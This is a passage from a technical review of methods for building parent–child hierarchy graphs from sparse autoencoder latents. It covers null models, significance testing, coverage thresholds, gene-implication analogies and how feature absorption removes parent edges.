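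SAEs without a fixed limit on active latents per input are closer to the first two datasets. Suppose half of all tokens have 20 active latents and half have 100. Then $\rho$ is 0.44, and the expected coverage for a parent with a firing rate of 2% rises from 0.020 to 0.029. That increase could make a weak association insignificant, but it could not account for an edge with a coverage of 0.9.

BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch, as *MetaSAEs* (2026) points out. *MetaSAEs* therefore calibrates a fixed threshold for each latent on 5 million tokens and counts co-firing with those thresholds. This makes the counts reproducible, but the number of active latents then varies from token to token, so a null model should preserve each token's number of active latents.

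*Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) describes a stricter null model that also preserves the number of firings connecting latents of each frequency to inputs with a given number of active latents. It therefore keeps any tendency of common latents to fire on inputs where many latents are active. This adds no constraint for a TopK SAE, where every input has the same number of active latents.

No SAE hierarchy paper appears to report a null model that preserves both sets of counts. The resampling-based calibration in *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* comes closest. Grandien and colleagues include random baselines, such as 0.5 for the share of edges whose parent is more abstract than the child. These baselines help judge the quality of a finished graph, but they do not estimate how many edges the procedure would have drawn without any hierarchy. The plain shuffle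 is nearly right for TopK SAEs, so this gap matters less than the lack of null models that preserve documents or domains.

### Testing hundreds of millions of pairs

A null model gives each pair a p-value, the probability that the two latents would share at least as many firings without the relation. With 6 × 10⁸ ordered pairs, 30 million would pass a cutoff of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Catalano and Mantegna use, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ here. The earlier case, 18 shared firings out of 20 with a parent that fires on 20% of inputs, just passes.

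However, passing a significance test is weak evidence that the child's firing implies the parent's. If the parent fires on 2% of inputs, a child that fires 20 times can pass with 9 shared firings, even though it fires more often without the parent than with it. "Dog" could be significantly related to "animal" with fewer than 100 shared tokens out of 2,000, a coverage below 0.05. The test can therefore screen out pairs that fire together by chance, but it cannot replace the coverage threshold.

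The correction also takes a lot of computation for null models that have no formula, because resolving a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹¹ by simulation requires about 12 billion randomised copies of the data. Estimating the share of edges that are false, called the false discovery rate, takes much less computation. The lasso procedure did this with 30 shuffled copies.

### Implication networks for genes

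Biologists have already built implication graphs at this scale. In *Boolean implication networks derived from large scale, whole genome microarray datasets*, Sahoo, Dill and colleagues (2008) looked for rules such as "if gene A is high, gene B is high" in gene activity data from thousands of samples. They set a threshold for each gene, then divided the samples into four groups for each pair of genes, according to whether each gene was high or low. A rule holds if the group that contradicts it is nearly empty by a statistical test. For "A high implies B high", that group is the samples with A high and B low, which correspond to the 100 tokens where "dog" fires without "animal".

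Two of their precautions would carry over to latents. They ignore samples close to a gene's threshold, where noise could put them on either side. They also require enough high and enough low values for each gene, because a gene that is almost always high would seem to be implied by every other gene. For latents, this second requirement guards against dense parents, but it is harder to apply to children, since most latents are inactive on more than 99% of inputs.

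About 3 billion pairs of human gene probes yielded 208 million implications, with an estimated false discovery rate of 0.01%. About 38 million are "high implies high", and 128 million are "high implies low", which would describe siblings that never fire together. Only 1% of all the implications are symmetric. The more recent *Boolean implication analysis of single-cell data predicts retinal cell type markers* estimates its false discovery rate from five random permutations of each variable. This is the plain shuffle again, so the low error rates in this field rule out chance as an explanation but don't rule out shared context.

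Some of the implications look like a hierarchy. One gene is active mainly in the cerebellum and another throughout the central nervous system, and the first implies the second because the cerebellum is part of that system. Others have the same form but aren't hierarchical. High activity of ACPP, a prostate-specific gene, implies high activity of RPS4Y1, a gene on the Y chromosome. The statistical evidence for this implication is excellent, but it holds because prostate tissue comes from males, not because ACPP is a special case of RPS4Y1.

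It is useful to examine the exceptions to a rule, as Sahoo and colleagues did. RPS4Y1 and XIST, a gene normally active only in female tissue, are almost never high together. Of 531 breast samples, all but six had the expected female pattern, and four of those six came from men, according to the sample descriptions. Sahoo and colleagues also looked for rules that hold in several species, and found 3.2 million shared by humans and mice. Keeping only the rules found in several species, or only the edges found in several corpora, removes accidents of one dataset, but an association as general as the one between prostates and Y chromosomes would remain.

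### When the context is the parent

Holding context fixed to remedy this creates another problem, because a general latent is often itself a context. Suppose that 20% of a corpus is code. A "code" latent fires on 95% of the code tokens and nowhere else, so it fires on 19% of all tokens. A "for loop" latent and a "copyright notice" latent both fire only inside code files, where programmers put licences at the top. A "variable name" latent fires on 30% of code tokens, or 6% of all tokens, and covers a "loop counter" latent at 0.95.

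| Parent and child | Coverage | Expected, plain shuffle | H, plain shuffle | Expected, shuffle within code | H, shuffle within code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "code" and "for loop" | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "code" and "copyright notice" | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "variable name" and "loop counter" | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

A for loop is a kind of code and a copyright notice is not, but both edges pass the plain shuffle test and both fail when the shuffle is done within code. No threshold can separate them, because their rows are identical. The third edge passes both tests. "Variable name" switches on and off inside code files, so the shared topic doesn't fully explain its overlap with "loop counter".

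Context-preserving null models are thus most useful low in a hierarchy, where parents vary within a document or domain. Near the top, where latents such as "code", "French" or "biology" track whole documents, testing against these models removes true edges along with false ones. An edge that fails the test is unconfirmed but not necessarily false, and deleting every such edge would leave the graph without most of its roots.

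Adding different text to the corpus can sometimes distinguish a parent–child relation from shared context. Copyright notices also appear at the front of books, so adding books would make the "copyright notice" latent fire without "code" and lower its coverage, while the "for loop" latent would still fire with "code". This works only if someone suspects the confounder and can find text where the child fires without the supposed parent. If the child never fires outside the shared context in any available text, its firing record fits both explanations equally well.

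## How the choice of thresholds changes the graph

Even with a good null model, drawing a graph requires four cutoffs: a minimum activation for a latent to count as firing, a minimum number of firings, a minimum coverage, and a maximum for the reverse conditional probability, P(child fires | parent fires). Each guards against a different error. Researchers have mostly set them by looking at the results.

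### The activation floor

If the floor is too low, weak, meaningless activations count as firings. These create false edges when they occur in a candidate parent, as with the time latent that fires weakly on political words. When they occur in a child, they are unrelated to the parent's firings, so they lower coverage and can remove true edges.

Setting the parent's activation floor too high also deletes true edges. Suppose "animal" fires on 1,900 of the 2,000 "dog" tokens, but exceeds a tenth of its maximum activation on only 1,500 of them. Raising the parent's floor from zero to a tenth of the maximum cuts coverage from 0.95 to 0.75. A floor set as a fraction of the maximum adapts to each latent's scale, but the maximum is a single value that tends to grow as more text is processed. A high quantile of the latent's activations would be more stable.

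Grandien and colleagues apply the TopK cut with $k = 64$ and then use a floor of zero. The 64 surviving values are nearly always positive, so a latent fires if it ranks in the top 64. The effective floor is therefore the 64th-largest value, which varies from image to image. A latent could fire at 0.3 on a plain image and be silent at 0.5 on a crowded one.

The latent ranked 65th may also have a positive value, and Grandien and colleagues consider it unclear whether such values are meaningful. The encoder may have detected a concept that ranked just below the cutoff, in which case the cutoff hides a parent that is present. Or the value may be interference from other concepts, which training does little to suppress because it never reaches the decoder. Counting these values would raise coverage for both true and false parents. If 600 of the 6,144 latents had positive values on each image, the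 average firing rate would rise from 1% to 10%, and the coverage expected by chance would rise with it.

For most SAEs, the cut used in training is the sensible default. An exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels, which was trained to reconstruct its input from the top 64 latents, the top 128, and so on up to all 6,144. Its lower-ranked activations contributed during training, so a cut at 64 discards some that matter. Grandien and colleagues apply the cut anyway so that they can compare all the SAEs at the same sparsity.

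The right floor also depends on the unit of counting. Winnicki and colleagues give each latent its own floor and count it as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds the floor. A latent is present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence of it. A low floor therefore distorts the counts much more in larger units, because one stray token is enough to mark a latent as present. Suppose a latent exceeds its floor by mistake on 0.1% of tokens, independently. It would appear in 2% of 20-token sentences, but in 98% of chapters with 200 such sentences, and so cover almost every other latent at the chapter level. Winnicki and colleagues link latents by the Jaccard index, which stays low between a common latent and a rare one, whereas the common latent's coverage of the rare one can still be high.

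### The minimum number of firings

Requiring a minimum number of firings guards against coverage that is high only because the sample is small. Sanderson and Croft removed very infrequent terms from their hierarchies, and Grandien and colleagues require at least 20 firings.

If a parent fires on all 20 of a child's firings, the measured coverage is 1. But a parent with a true coverage of $p$ would do this with probability $p^{20}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.86. The one-sided 95% lower bound on coverage is therefore only about 0.86. For $n$ perfect firings the bound is

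$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n},$$

which first exceeds 0.9 at $n = 29$. At the cutoff of 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues use, even a perfect record on 20 to 28 firings cannot establish that an edge belongs in the graph. Each exception raises the requirement:

| Child firings without the parent | Total firings needed for a lower bound above 0.9 | Measured coverage at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1.00 |
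| 1 | 46 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 61 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 103 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 167 | 0.94 |

For the same measured coverage, the lower bound therefore rises with the number of times the child fires. At a measured coverage of 0.95, it is 0.78 for a child with 20 firings, 0.92 for one with 200, and 0.94 for one with 2,000.

These figures assume that every firing counts equally and independently. With scores weighted by the child's activation, a rough substitute for $n$ is the effective number of firings,

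$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_x f_c(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x f_c(x)^2}.$$

A child latent that fires 100 times, ten times at strength 10 and ninety times at strength 1, has an effective number of firings of only 33. Clustering of firings within documents reduces this number further.

Raising the minimum number of firings excludes the rarest latents, which are often the most specific ones that belong at the bottom of the hierarchy. Using more data is better where possible. A latent that fires on one image in 100,000 needs about 2.9 million images to reach 29 firings.

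Cao and colleagues instead set a minimum firing rate for parents. When they assign children in a Tree SAE, they consider only parents that fire at least once every 50,000 tokens, because they observed that rarer latents should not be divided further. They chose this minimum based on meaning rather than sample size. Over their 500 million training tokens, a parent at the minimum would fire about 10,000 times.

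### The coverage cutoff

Published cutoffs range from 0.1 to 0.9, but they apply to different quantities. The least familiar quantity comes from *Tree Methodology*, a note on generating trees of latents for an online viewer. The method starts from a latent in one SAE, looks for its children in a larger SAE, and then looks for their children in a still larger one. It scores each candidate child by masked cosine similarity (MCS) on the child's tokens, multiplied by the child's maximum activation divided by the parent's. The last column below converts each cutoff into plain coverage, assuming all activations are equal.

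| Source | Cutoff | Quantity | Unit of counting | Plain coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 0.1 | Share of one latent's firings on which the other fires | Abstract | 0.1 |
| *Tree Methodology* | 0.6 | MCS times the ratio of maximum activations | Token | 0.36 |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | 0.75 | Coverage weighted by the child's activation | Image patch | 0.75 |
| Sanderson and Croft | 0.8 | Share of one term's documents that contain the other | Document | 0.8 |
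| Grandien and colleagues | 0.9 | Coverage weighted by the child's activation | Mainly whole images | 0.9 |

The MCS threshold of 0.6 is quite loose. Coverage, weighted by the child's squared activations, is always at least the square of the MCS, so a threshold of 0.6 guarantees weighted coverage of only 0.36. Guaranteeing 0.9 would take a threshold of about 0.95.

The ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's also affects which pairs pass. If the child's maximum is half the parent's, the pair fails even with a cosine of 1. If it is twice the parent's, a cosine of 0.3 is enough, which corresponds to a coverage of 0.09 if each latent's activations are all equal when it fires. The author added the ratio to ignore latents that don't fire very much, but isn't sure it is necessary.

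A loose cutoff suits these trees, which are meant to group small sets of latents that show absorption. Absorption lowers coverage, so a strict cutoff would exclude those sets. O'Neill and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.1 only as a filter before building a spanning tree. As a definition of parenthood, it would let a fully covered child count as a parent of its own parent, unless the parent fired at least ten times as often as the child.

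Wittenmayer and Grandien use the same formula, so their cutoffs are easier to compare. But a cutoff of 0.9 doesn't necessarily give a stricter graph than 0.75, because whole images produce more accidental overlap than patches do. Wittenmayer and colleagues say their cutoff depends on the SAE, though they found that 0.75 transfers well across SAEs and datasets. Grandien and colleagues chose 0.9 to balance consistent firing against keeping the graph large enough to study.

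### What changes when the cutoff moves

Grandien and colleagues varied their cutoff on CLIP. This mainly changed the average coverage of the edges, the correlation between the strengths of parents and their strongest children, and the size of the graph, which shrank noticeably at very high cutoffs. The comparison between types of SAE stayed largely the same.

This is good evidence for their conclusions about which SAEs form better hierarchies, but it provides little evidence about particular edges. Average coverage has to rise with the cutoff because the cutoff selects for coverage. The tests of whether parents are more abstract than children and whether siblings resemble each other were not among the measures that changed most, so they are unlikely to identify a best cutoff.

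Two of the cleaning steps act as further cutoffs, and Grandien and colleagues tested what happens without them:

| Step left out | SAEs mainly affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting latents with too many children | Flat TopK | Larger graph, less coherent latents, parents fire with a child less often |
| Deleting small groups | Flat TopK and one with grouped sparsity penalties | The same effects, and parents are more often weaker than their children |
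| Transitive reduction | Matryoshka with nested sparsity levels | More edges, with the quality scores essentially unchanged |

Both deletions improve the average quality of the remaining groups, even if they also remove some good ones. The limit on children scales with the size of the dictionary. At 5%, it is 308 children in a dictionary of 6,144 latents but over 6,500 in one of 131,000, so a very broad false parent could survive in the larger dictionary.

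Grandien and colleagues also replaced conditional probability with MCS. The main trends held, but the latents were less coherent on average in every SAE for which they could build both graphs. For example, the monosemanticity score fell from 0.598 to 0.567 in the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels. Coverage was also substantially lower, as expected, since MCS doesn't control it directly.

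More surprisingly, the strengths of parents and children also matched less well under MCS, even though MCS uses both strengths. One possible reason is that a high cosine doesn't require a positive correlation. If the parent's activations on two tokens are 10 and 9 and the child's are 9 and 10, the cosine is 0.99, even though the parent's activation falls as the child's rises.

The worst case was a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. Conditional probability produced an empty graph for this SAE, which is better than the graph of 504 latents that MCS produced, where average coverage was 0.12 and the parent was more abstract than the child on only 3% of edges.

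### Activation strengths or plain counts

Cao and colleagues compared four versions of MCS on Tree SAEs at four sparsity levels. The versions used either activation strengths or only whether each latent fired, with or without scaling by maximum activations. For each SAE they sampled 100 parents from the more active half of the dictionary and used each version to pick children. A pair counted as a success if both latents ranked in the top five for the child's probe.

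Plain firing records without scaling did best at every sparsity level, and activation strengths with scaling did worst. With plain records, MCS ranks candidates in the same order as coverage, so the simplest measure gave the best results. Plain records count weak parent firings in full, so this result somewhat eases the concern about them. In these SAEs, using activation strengths probably removed more genuine pairs than false ones.

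But the test is biased towards one definition of parenthood. A method scores well by finding pairs that meet the reconstruction condition of Cao and colleagues, in SAEs that they designed to meet it. The gating in a Tree SAE also gives every assigned child a coverage of 1, however much the strengths vary, which gives plain records an advantage that they wouldn't have in a flat dictionary. The test ranks candidates without a cutoff, so it can't be used to decide where to set one.

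### Near-duplicates and the reverse conditional

High coverage in both directions suggests that two latents are copies of each other rather than a parent and a child. Sanderson and Croft's ceiling, $P(y \mid x) < 1$, is too high to exclude near-duplicates.

As the coverage cutoff falls, more pairs of near-duplicate latents pass it in both directions, and each pair forms a loop in the graph. Two latents with equal firing rates cover each other at a cutoff of $t$ once their Jaccard index reaches $t/(2-t)$, which is 0.82 for a cutoff of 0.9, 0.60 for 0.75, and 0.43 for 0.6. Directing edges by firing rate removes the loop but still makes one duplicate the parent of the other. If two duplicates fire 2,010 and 2,000 times, a difference of ten firings determines which one becomes the parent.

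A lower ceiling on the reverse conditional requires the parent to be much more general than the child. With a coverage of at least 0.9 and a reverse conditional of at most 0.5, the parent must fire at least 1.8 times as often as the child. But a low ceiling also removes correct edges when a parent has one dominant child. If "racket" fires on 70% of the images where "tennis" does, a ceiling of 0.5 deletes the edge between them.

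How much this matters depends on the SAE. Grandien and colleagues measured the Jaccard index between siblings to look for redundant latents:

| SAE | Average on CLIP | Average on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 0.320 | 0.214 |

In the last of these, about 1,700 of the 3,341 latents in the CLIP graph, or around half, have a Jaccard index above 0.5 with at least one sibling. On DINOv2, about 700 latents do. On CLIP, the average index with the closest sibling is 0.065 at the top level and between 0.45 and 0.49 at every level below it.

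This SAE also has by far the deepest graph, with 1,147 latents at the third level or below, compared with about 80 for the flat SAE. Some of that depth may come from latents that are near-copies of one another. The similarity score for siblings doesn't reveal this, because duplicates get the highest scores. The Jaccard figures also describe siblings, so they don't show how many edges join duplicates. Grandien and colleagues caution that very similar latents are hard to distinguish automatically from redundant ones.

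In Tree SAEs, Cao and colleagues found that children of the same parent fire together less than 3% of the time, which they take as a sign that the children represent different cases. For a flat dictionary, low average overlap between siblings means that a ceiling on that overlap would probably remove few edges, but checking this takes little compute.

### Setting cutoffs from error rates

None of these papers derives all its cutoffs from stated error rates. The calculations above suggest a way to do it, which is a proposal and not an established standard:

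1. Define firing by the rule used in training, such as the TopK cut. Repeat the analysis with a higher floor for parents, and flag edges that disappear.
2. Choose a minimum coverage and compare it with the 95% lower bound instead of the measured value. This makes a separate minimum number of firings unnecessary, since small samples have low bounds. Where firings cluster, count documents or images instead of tokens.
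3. Merge pairs that pass in both directions, after checking a sample by hand. If many of the remaining pairs have similar firing rates, add a ceiling on the reverse conditional.
4. Run the same steps on shuffled data that preserves documents or domains. Divide the average number of edges found there by the number in the real graph, and raise the cutoff until this ratio falls below a stated rate, such as 1%.
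5. Draw the graph at a range of cutoffs, such as 0.7 to 0.95, and label each edge with the highest one it survives.

The shuffled data are necessary because a 95% bound applies to one pair at a time. About one in 20 pairs whose true coverage is just below the cutoff will still pass, and a dictionary with hundreds of millions of pairs may contain many of these. Near the top of the graph, the shuffle also reproduces true edges, so the estimated rate of false edges will be too high there.

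Showing a range of cutoffs also helps separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the amount of data. In the running example, the edge from "animal" to "dog" survives up to a cutoff of 0.94, and the edge from "dog" to "poodle" up to 0.92. If a "toy poodle" latent fires 20 times, 19 of them with "poodle", its measured coverage is also 0.95, but its edge survives only up to 0.78 because it fires so rarely. The hierarchy therefore stops at "poodle" at a cutoff of 0.9 and has another level at 0.75. More text could settle whether that level belongs there, but it would not help with an edge between two common latents whose coverage is really 0.75, because the exceptions could come from a loose association or from a true parent that fails to fire.

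## How feature absorption removes parents from the graph

A coverage rule assumes that a parent latent fires wherever its feature is present. Feature absorption breaks this assumption on the inputs where a child fires, which are the ones the rule examines. For example, the "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied does not fire on the word "short", because a latent for that word already adds the "S" direction to the reconstruction. Although "short" always starts with "S", those tokens provide no evidence for a coverage rule that the "short" latent implies the "starts with S" latent.

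### Why the sparsity penalty rewards a silent parent

Chanin and colleagues prove in a simple case that absorption lowers the training loss. Suppose a network represents a parent feature by the direction $f_1$ and a child feature by $f_2$, which are perpendicular and of length 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation $h$ is $0$, $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$. The SAE has one latent for each feature and no biases, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child absorbs:

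$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad w_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches its feature. As $\delta$ grows, the parent's encoder responds less when the child is present, and the child's decoder supplies the missing part of the parent.

| Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | $0$ | 0 |
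| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ | 1 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ | $2 - \delta$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty matters. If parent and child occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average L1 penalty is

$$\lambda\left[p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}\right].$$

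It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent does not fire on any input that contains the child.

The result also holds when decoders have unit length. Without that constraint, the child's decoder gets longer as $\delta$ grows, so a smaller activation produces the same output. With unit-length decoders, the child's activation rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the sum on inputs with both features is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

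The proof compares only solutions of this form. To test which solution training reaches, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a child feature occurred only alongside its parent, the parent latent's activation was 0 on inputs with both features, and the child latent's was 1.42, almost exactly the predicted $\sqrt{2}$. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

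### Penalising the number of active latents

An L1 penalty falls with every small increase in $\delta$, but the number of active latents on inputs with both features stays at 2 until absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$, when it drops to 1. This number is the relevant measure of sparsity in a TopK SAE, where each active latent uses up a slot.

Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE, although one might hope that training would rarely find a reward that comes only at the end. The SAE allowed an average of two active latents per input, and the data had 12 features. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of the parent's inputs, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. That makes an average of 2.14 features per input, slightly more than the SAE can represent separately. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed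 to 1.9, which is within the limit of two.

A penalty on the count can also remove children instead of parents. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for the case where one shared direction replaces several child latents. With $k$ children active at once and a residual scale of $\alpha$, the shared direction alone is cheaper than separate child latents when the penalty exceeds

$$\lambda_c(k, \alpha) = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

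If each child has a distinctive part of length $\alpha$, using only the parent in place of $k$ active children saves $k-1$ latents but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ for each child. When only one child is active, this saves no latents, so no penalty is high enough to favor using only the parent. This kind of collapse is therefore a risk mainly for children that occur together, and much less for alternatives such as dogs and cats.

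### From weaker activations to lost coverage

With a firing floor of zero, the derivation implies that coverage is 1 for every $\delta$ below 1, because the parent still fires, however weakly. At $\delta = 1$, coverage drops to 0.

Varying feature strengths soften this. If the parent feature has strength $m$ and the child feature has strength $c$, the parent latent's activation is $m - \delta c$ or zero, whichever is larger. It therefore fires only where $m > \delta c$. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary in their toy model and observed these activations when the child's strength was 1:

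| Strength of parent feature | Activation of parent latent | Activation of child latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a $\delta$ of about 0.78. This is called partial absorption. The parent latent now fires only to correct the reconstruction when the parent feature is stronger than the fixed amount built into the child's decoder.

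Suppose the parent's strength follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Coverage is then 0.98 at $\delta = 0.8$, 0.84 at $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.50 at $\delta = 1$. An edge can therefore have almost perfect coverage after absorption has removed most of the parent's activation, and a little more absorption then removes the edge.

The strength of the sparsity penalty can determine whether the parent latent fires alongside its child. In another experiment in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, the parent latent still fired at 0.61 on inputs with both features, so its coverage would be about 0.95. Raising the coefficient to 0.02 stopped it from firing on those inputs, reducing coverage to zero on the same data. The stronger penalty also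 made reconstruction somewhat less accurate. When the child occurred alone, the SAE reconstructed only half of it and added half of the absent parent.

The running example shows what this does to a graph. "Animal" fires on 1,900 of the 2,000 "dog" tokens. Suppose that absorption silences it on 80% of those 1,900:

| | Before absorption | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which both fire | 1,900 | 380 |
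| Tokens on which "animal" fires | 20,000 | 18,480 |
| Coverage of "dog" by "animal" | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Shared tokens expected by chance | 40 | 37 |

At a cutoff of 0.9, the edge disappears once absorption affects more than 5% of the shared tokens. The limit rises to 21% at a cutoff of 0.75, and to 89% at the 0.1 that O'Neill and colleagues use as a first filter. The highest cutoffs are the best at excluding loose associations, but also the most vulnerable to absorption.

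Weighting by the child's activation usually lowers coverage further. If "dog" has a mean activation of 2 on the absorbed tokens and 1 elsewhere, weighted coverage is 0.11.

The pair in the table still shares ten times as many tokens as chance predicts, so a significance test would easily detect a relation. With complete absorption, the two latents would never fire together, just like two mutually exclusive siblings, and this evidence would disappear.

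### Orphans and flattened hierarchies

Absorption probably doesn't remove edges evenly. In the derivation, it reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda \delta p_{11}$, so absorbing "animal" into a latent that fires on 2,000 tokens reduces the penalty ten times as much as absorbing it into one that fires on 200. But real features overlap, so subtracting a child's direction from the parent's encoder also disturbs the parent's activation on other inputs. Without this disturbance, every child would eventually absorb its parent. Absorption into a frequent child is more likely to reduce the penalty enough to outweigh it, so a graph might keep the edge from "animal" to "pangolin" and lose the one to "dog". This is only a prediction, because Chanin and colleagues report absorption by letter, layer, dictionary size and sparsity, but not by the frequency of the child.

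What happens to a child that loses its parent depends on which latents it absorbs. Take the chain from "animal" to "dog" to "poodle":

- If "dog" absorbs "animal" and "poodle" absorbs both, no two of the latents fire together. The chain becomes three isolated latents.
- If "poodle" absorbs only "dog", then "animal" still covers "poodle", and transitive reduction no longer has a path through "dog" that would justify deleting the direct edge. "Poodle" becomes a sibling of "dog".

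Cleaning steps can add to the losses from absorption. Grandien and colleagues delete any root with fewer than five descendants, so a parent with seven children that loses three of them to absorption disappears from the graph along with the other four.

Absorption can even reverse an edge if the cutoff is loose. Suppose the dog feature is present on 2,000 tokens and a "labrador" latent fires on 1,000 of them. Absorption into "labrador" stops the "dog" latent from firing on 900 of those 1,000 tokens, and absorption into other breed latents stops it on 300 more, so "dog" fires on only 800. The two latents share 100 tokens, enough to pass a cutoff of 0.1 in either direction. Since "labrador" now fires more often than "dog", a rule based on firing rates labels "labrador" the parent.

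No experiment described here measures reattachment or reversal in a real SAE. Shallow graphs, on the other hand, are common. Grandien and colleagues counted the latents at each level of their CLIP graphs, with roots at level 1:

| SAE | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 161 | 1,880 | 79 | 1 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 84 | 926 | 2 | 0 |
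| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 371 | 1,823 | 949 | 198 |

The flat SAE fits the prediction, but the second row counts against it. Nested dictionary sizes are meant to reduce absorption, and Grandien and colleagues think they do, yet the nested SAE's graph is even shallower than the flat one's. They suggest that the nested SAE learns mostly abstract latents, which would leave few specific ones to fill the lower levels. The deepest graph also contains many near-duplicates, which can create extra levels. Depth is therefore weak evidence for or against absorption.

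A somewhat better sign of absorption is that parents in the flat SAE rarely fire together with any of their children. Absorption predicts this because a parent absorbed by its children fires mainly on the tokens they don't cover. In the "dog" example, the share of "animal" tokens on which "dog" also fires drops from 9.5% to 2.1%. But a dictionary that lacks latents for many special cases would give the same result.

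### Measuring absorption with spelling

To find absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used their first-letter probes as the standard for where a feature is present. They gave the model prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan" beginning with T and "mirth" with M, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained the probes on the activations at that word's token and held back 20% of the words for testing.

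They then looked for absorption in four steps:

1. Find the main latents for each letter. Where a letter's feature has split, an extra latent counts only if it raises the F1 score of a small classifier by more than 0.03.
2. Collect words on which all of these latents are silent but the probe identifies the letter correctly.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer, by approximating the effect of setting it to zero. The answer is measured as the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the others.
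4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent points at least slightly towards the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues say the exact cutoffs matter little. For example, any required lead between 0.5 and 3 should work as well.

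Step 3 is the main strength of this test because it shows that the model's spelling depends on the absorbing latent, whereas a cosine alone could be a coincidence. It also limits the test to the first 18 layers of Gemma-2-2B, because later layers have already moved the spelling information to another token.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested. These included hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The study also trained L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It showed no obvious pattern across layers but varied a lot between letters.

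The effect of width also appears on a larger benchmark. *SAEBench* (2025) concludes that larger dictionaries can be worse at isolating concepts unless their design is hierarchical. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that increasing the benchmark's dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every type of SAE but worsened absorption for every type except Matryoshka. It also notes that a later audit found many of the benchmark's scores too noisy to separate SAE variants, but didn't test the absorption score. Still, two sets of experiments agree on the direction. This makes it harder to build a graph, because a larger dictionary offers more specific children but is more likely to stop their parents from firing with them.

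A parent with a low absorption rate can still lose edges, because the rate is an average over all the parent's words, while each edge depends on the words of one child. Suppose 1,000 words start with "S" and 50 of them have their own latents, each of which completely absorbs the letter. The absorption rate is 5%, but "starts with S" has a coverage of zero for each of the 50 latents.

The measure is also conservative, as Chanin and colleagues point out, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the letter together and cases where the main latent fires weakly. Missing the weak firings matters less for a graph with a floor of zero, since they still count towards coverage. A bigger limitation is that spelling is an unusual hierarchy. Each letter has thousands of possible children, many of them single words, and absorption may be more or less common where a parent has a few broad children.

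### Soft absorption

An edge that survives can still show signs of absorption. Grandien and colleagues call the weakening of a parent that keeps firing "soft" absorption, and they look for it with two scores. Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent is at least as strong as the child, given that both fire:

$$s_{ad}(p, c) = P\left(f_p(x) \geq f_c(x) \mid p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}\right).$$

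Conditional correlation is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, over all inputs on which at least one child fires.

The flat TopK SAE scored low on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs did better overall but remained susceptible to absorption. In an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, parents and children fired together reliably, but their strengths were still poorly correlated. The average correlation was above zero for every type of SAE, but each type had many groups with a negative correlation, in which the parent weakens as its children get stronger. For every SAE except the one with the built-in hierarchy, the graphs only include edges with coverage of at least 0.9, which excludes most pairs with severe absorption from the start.

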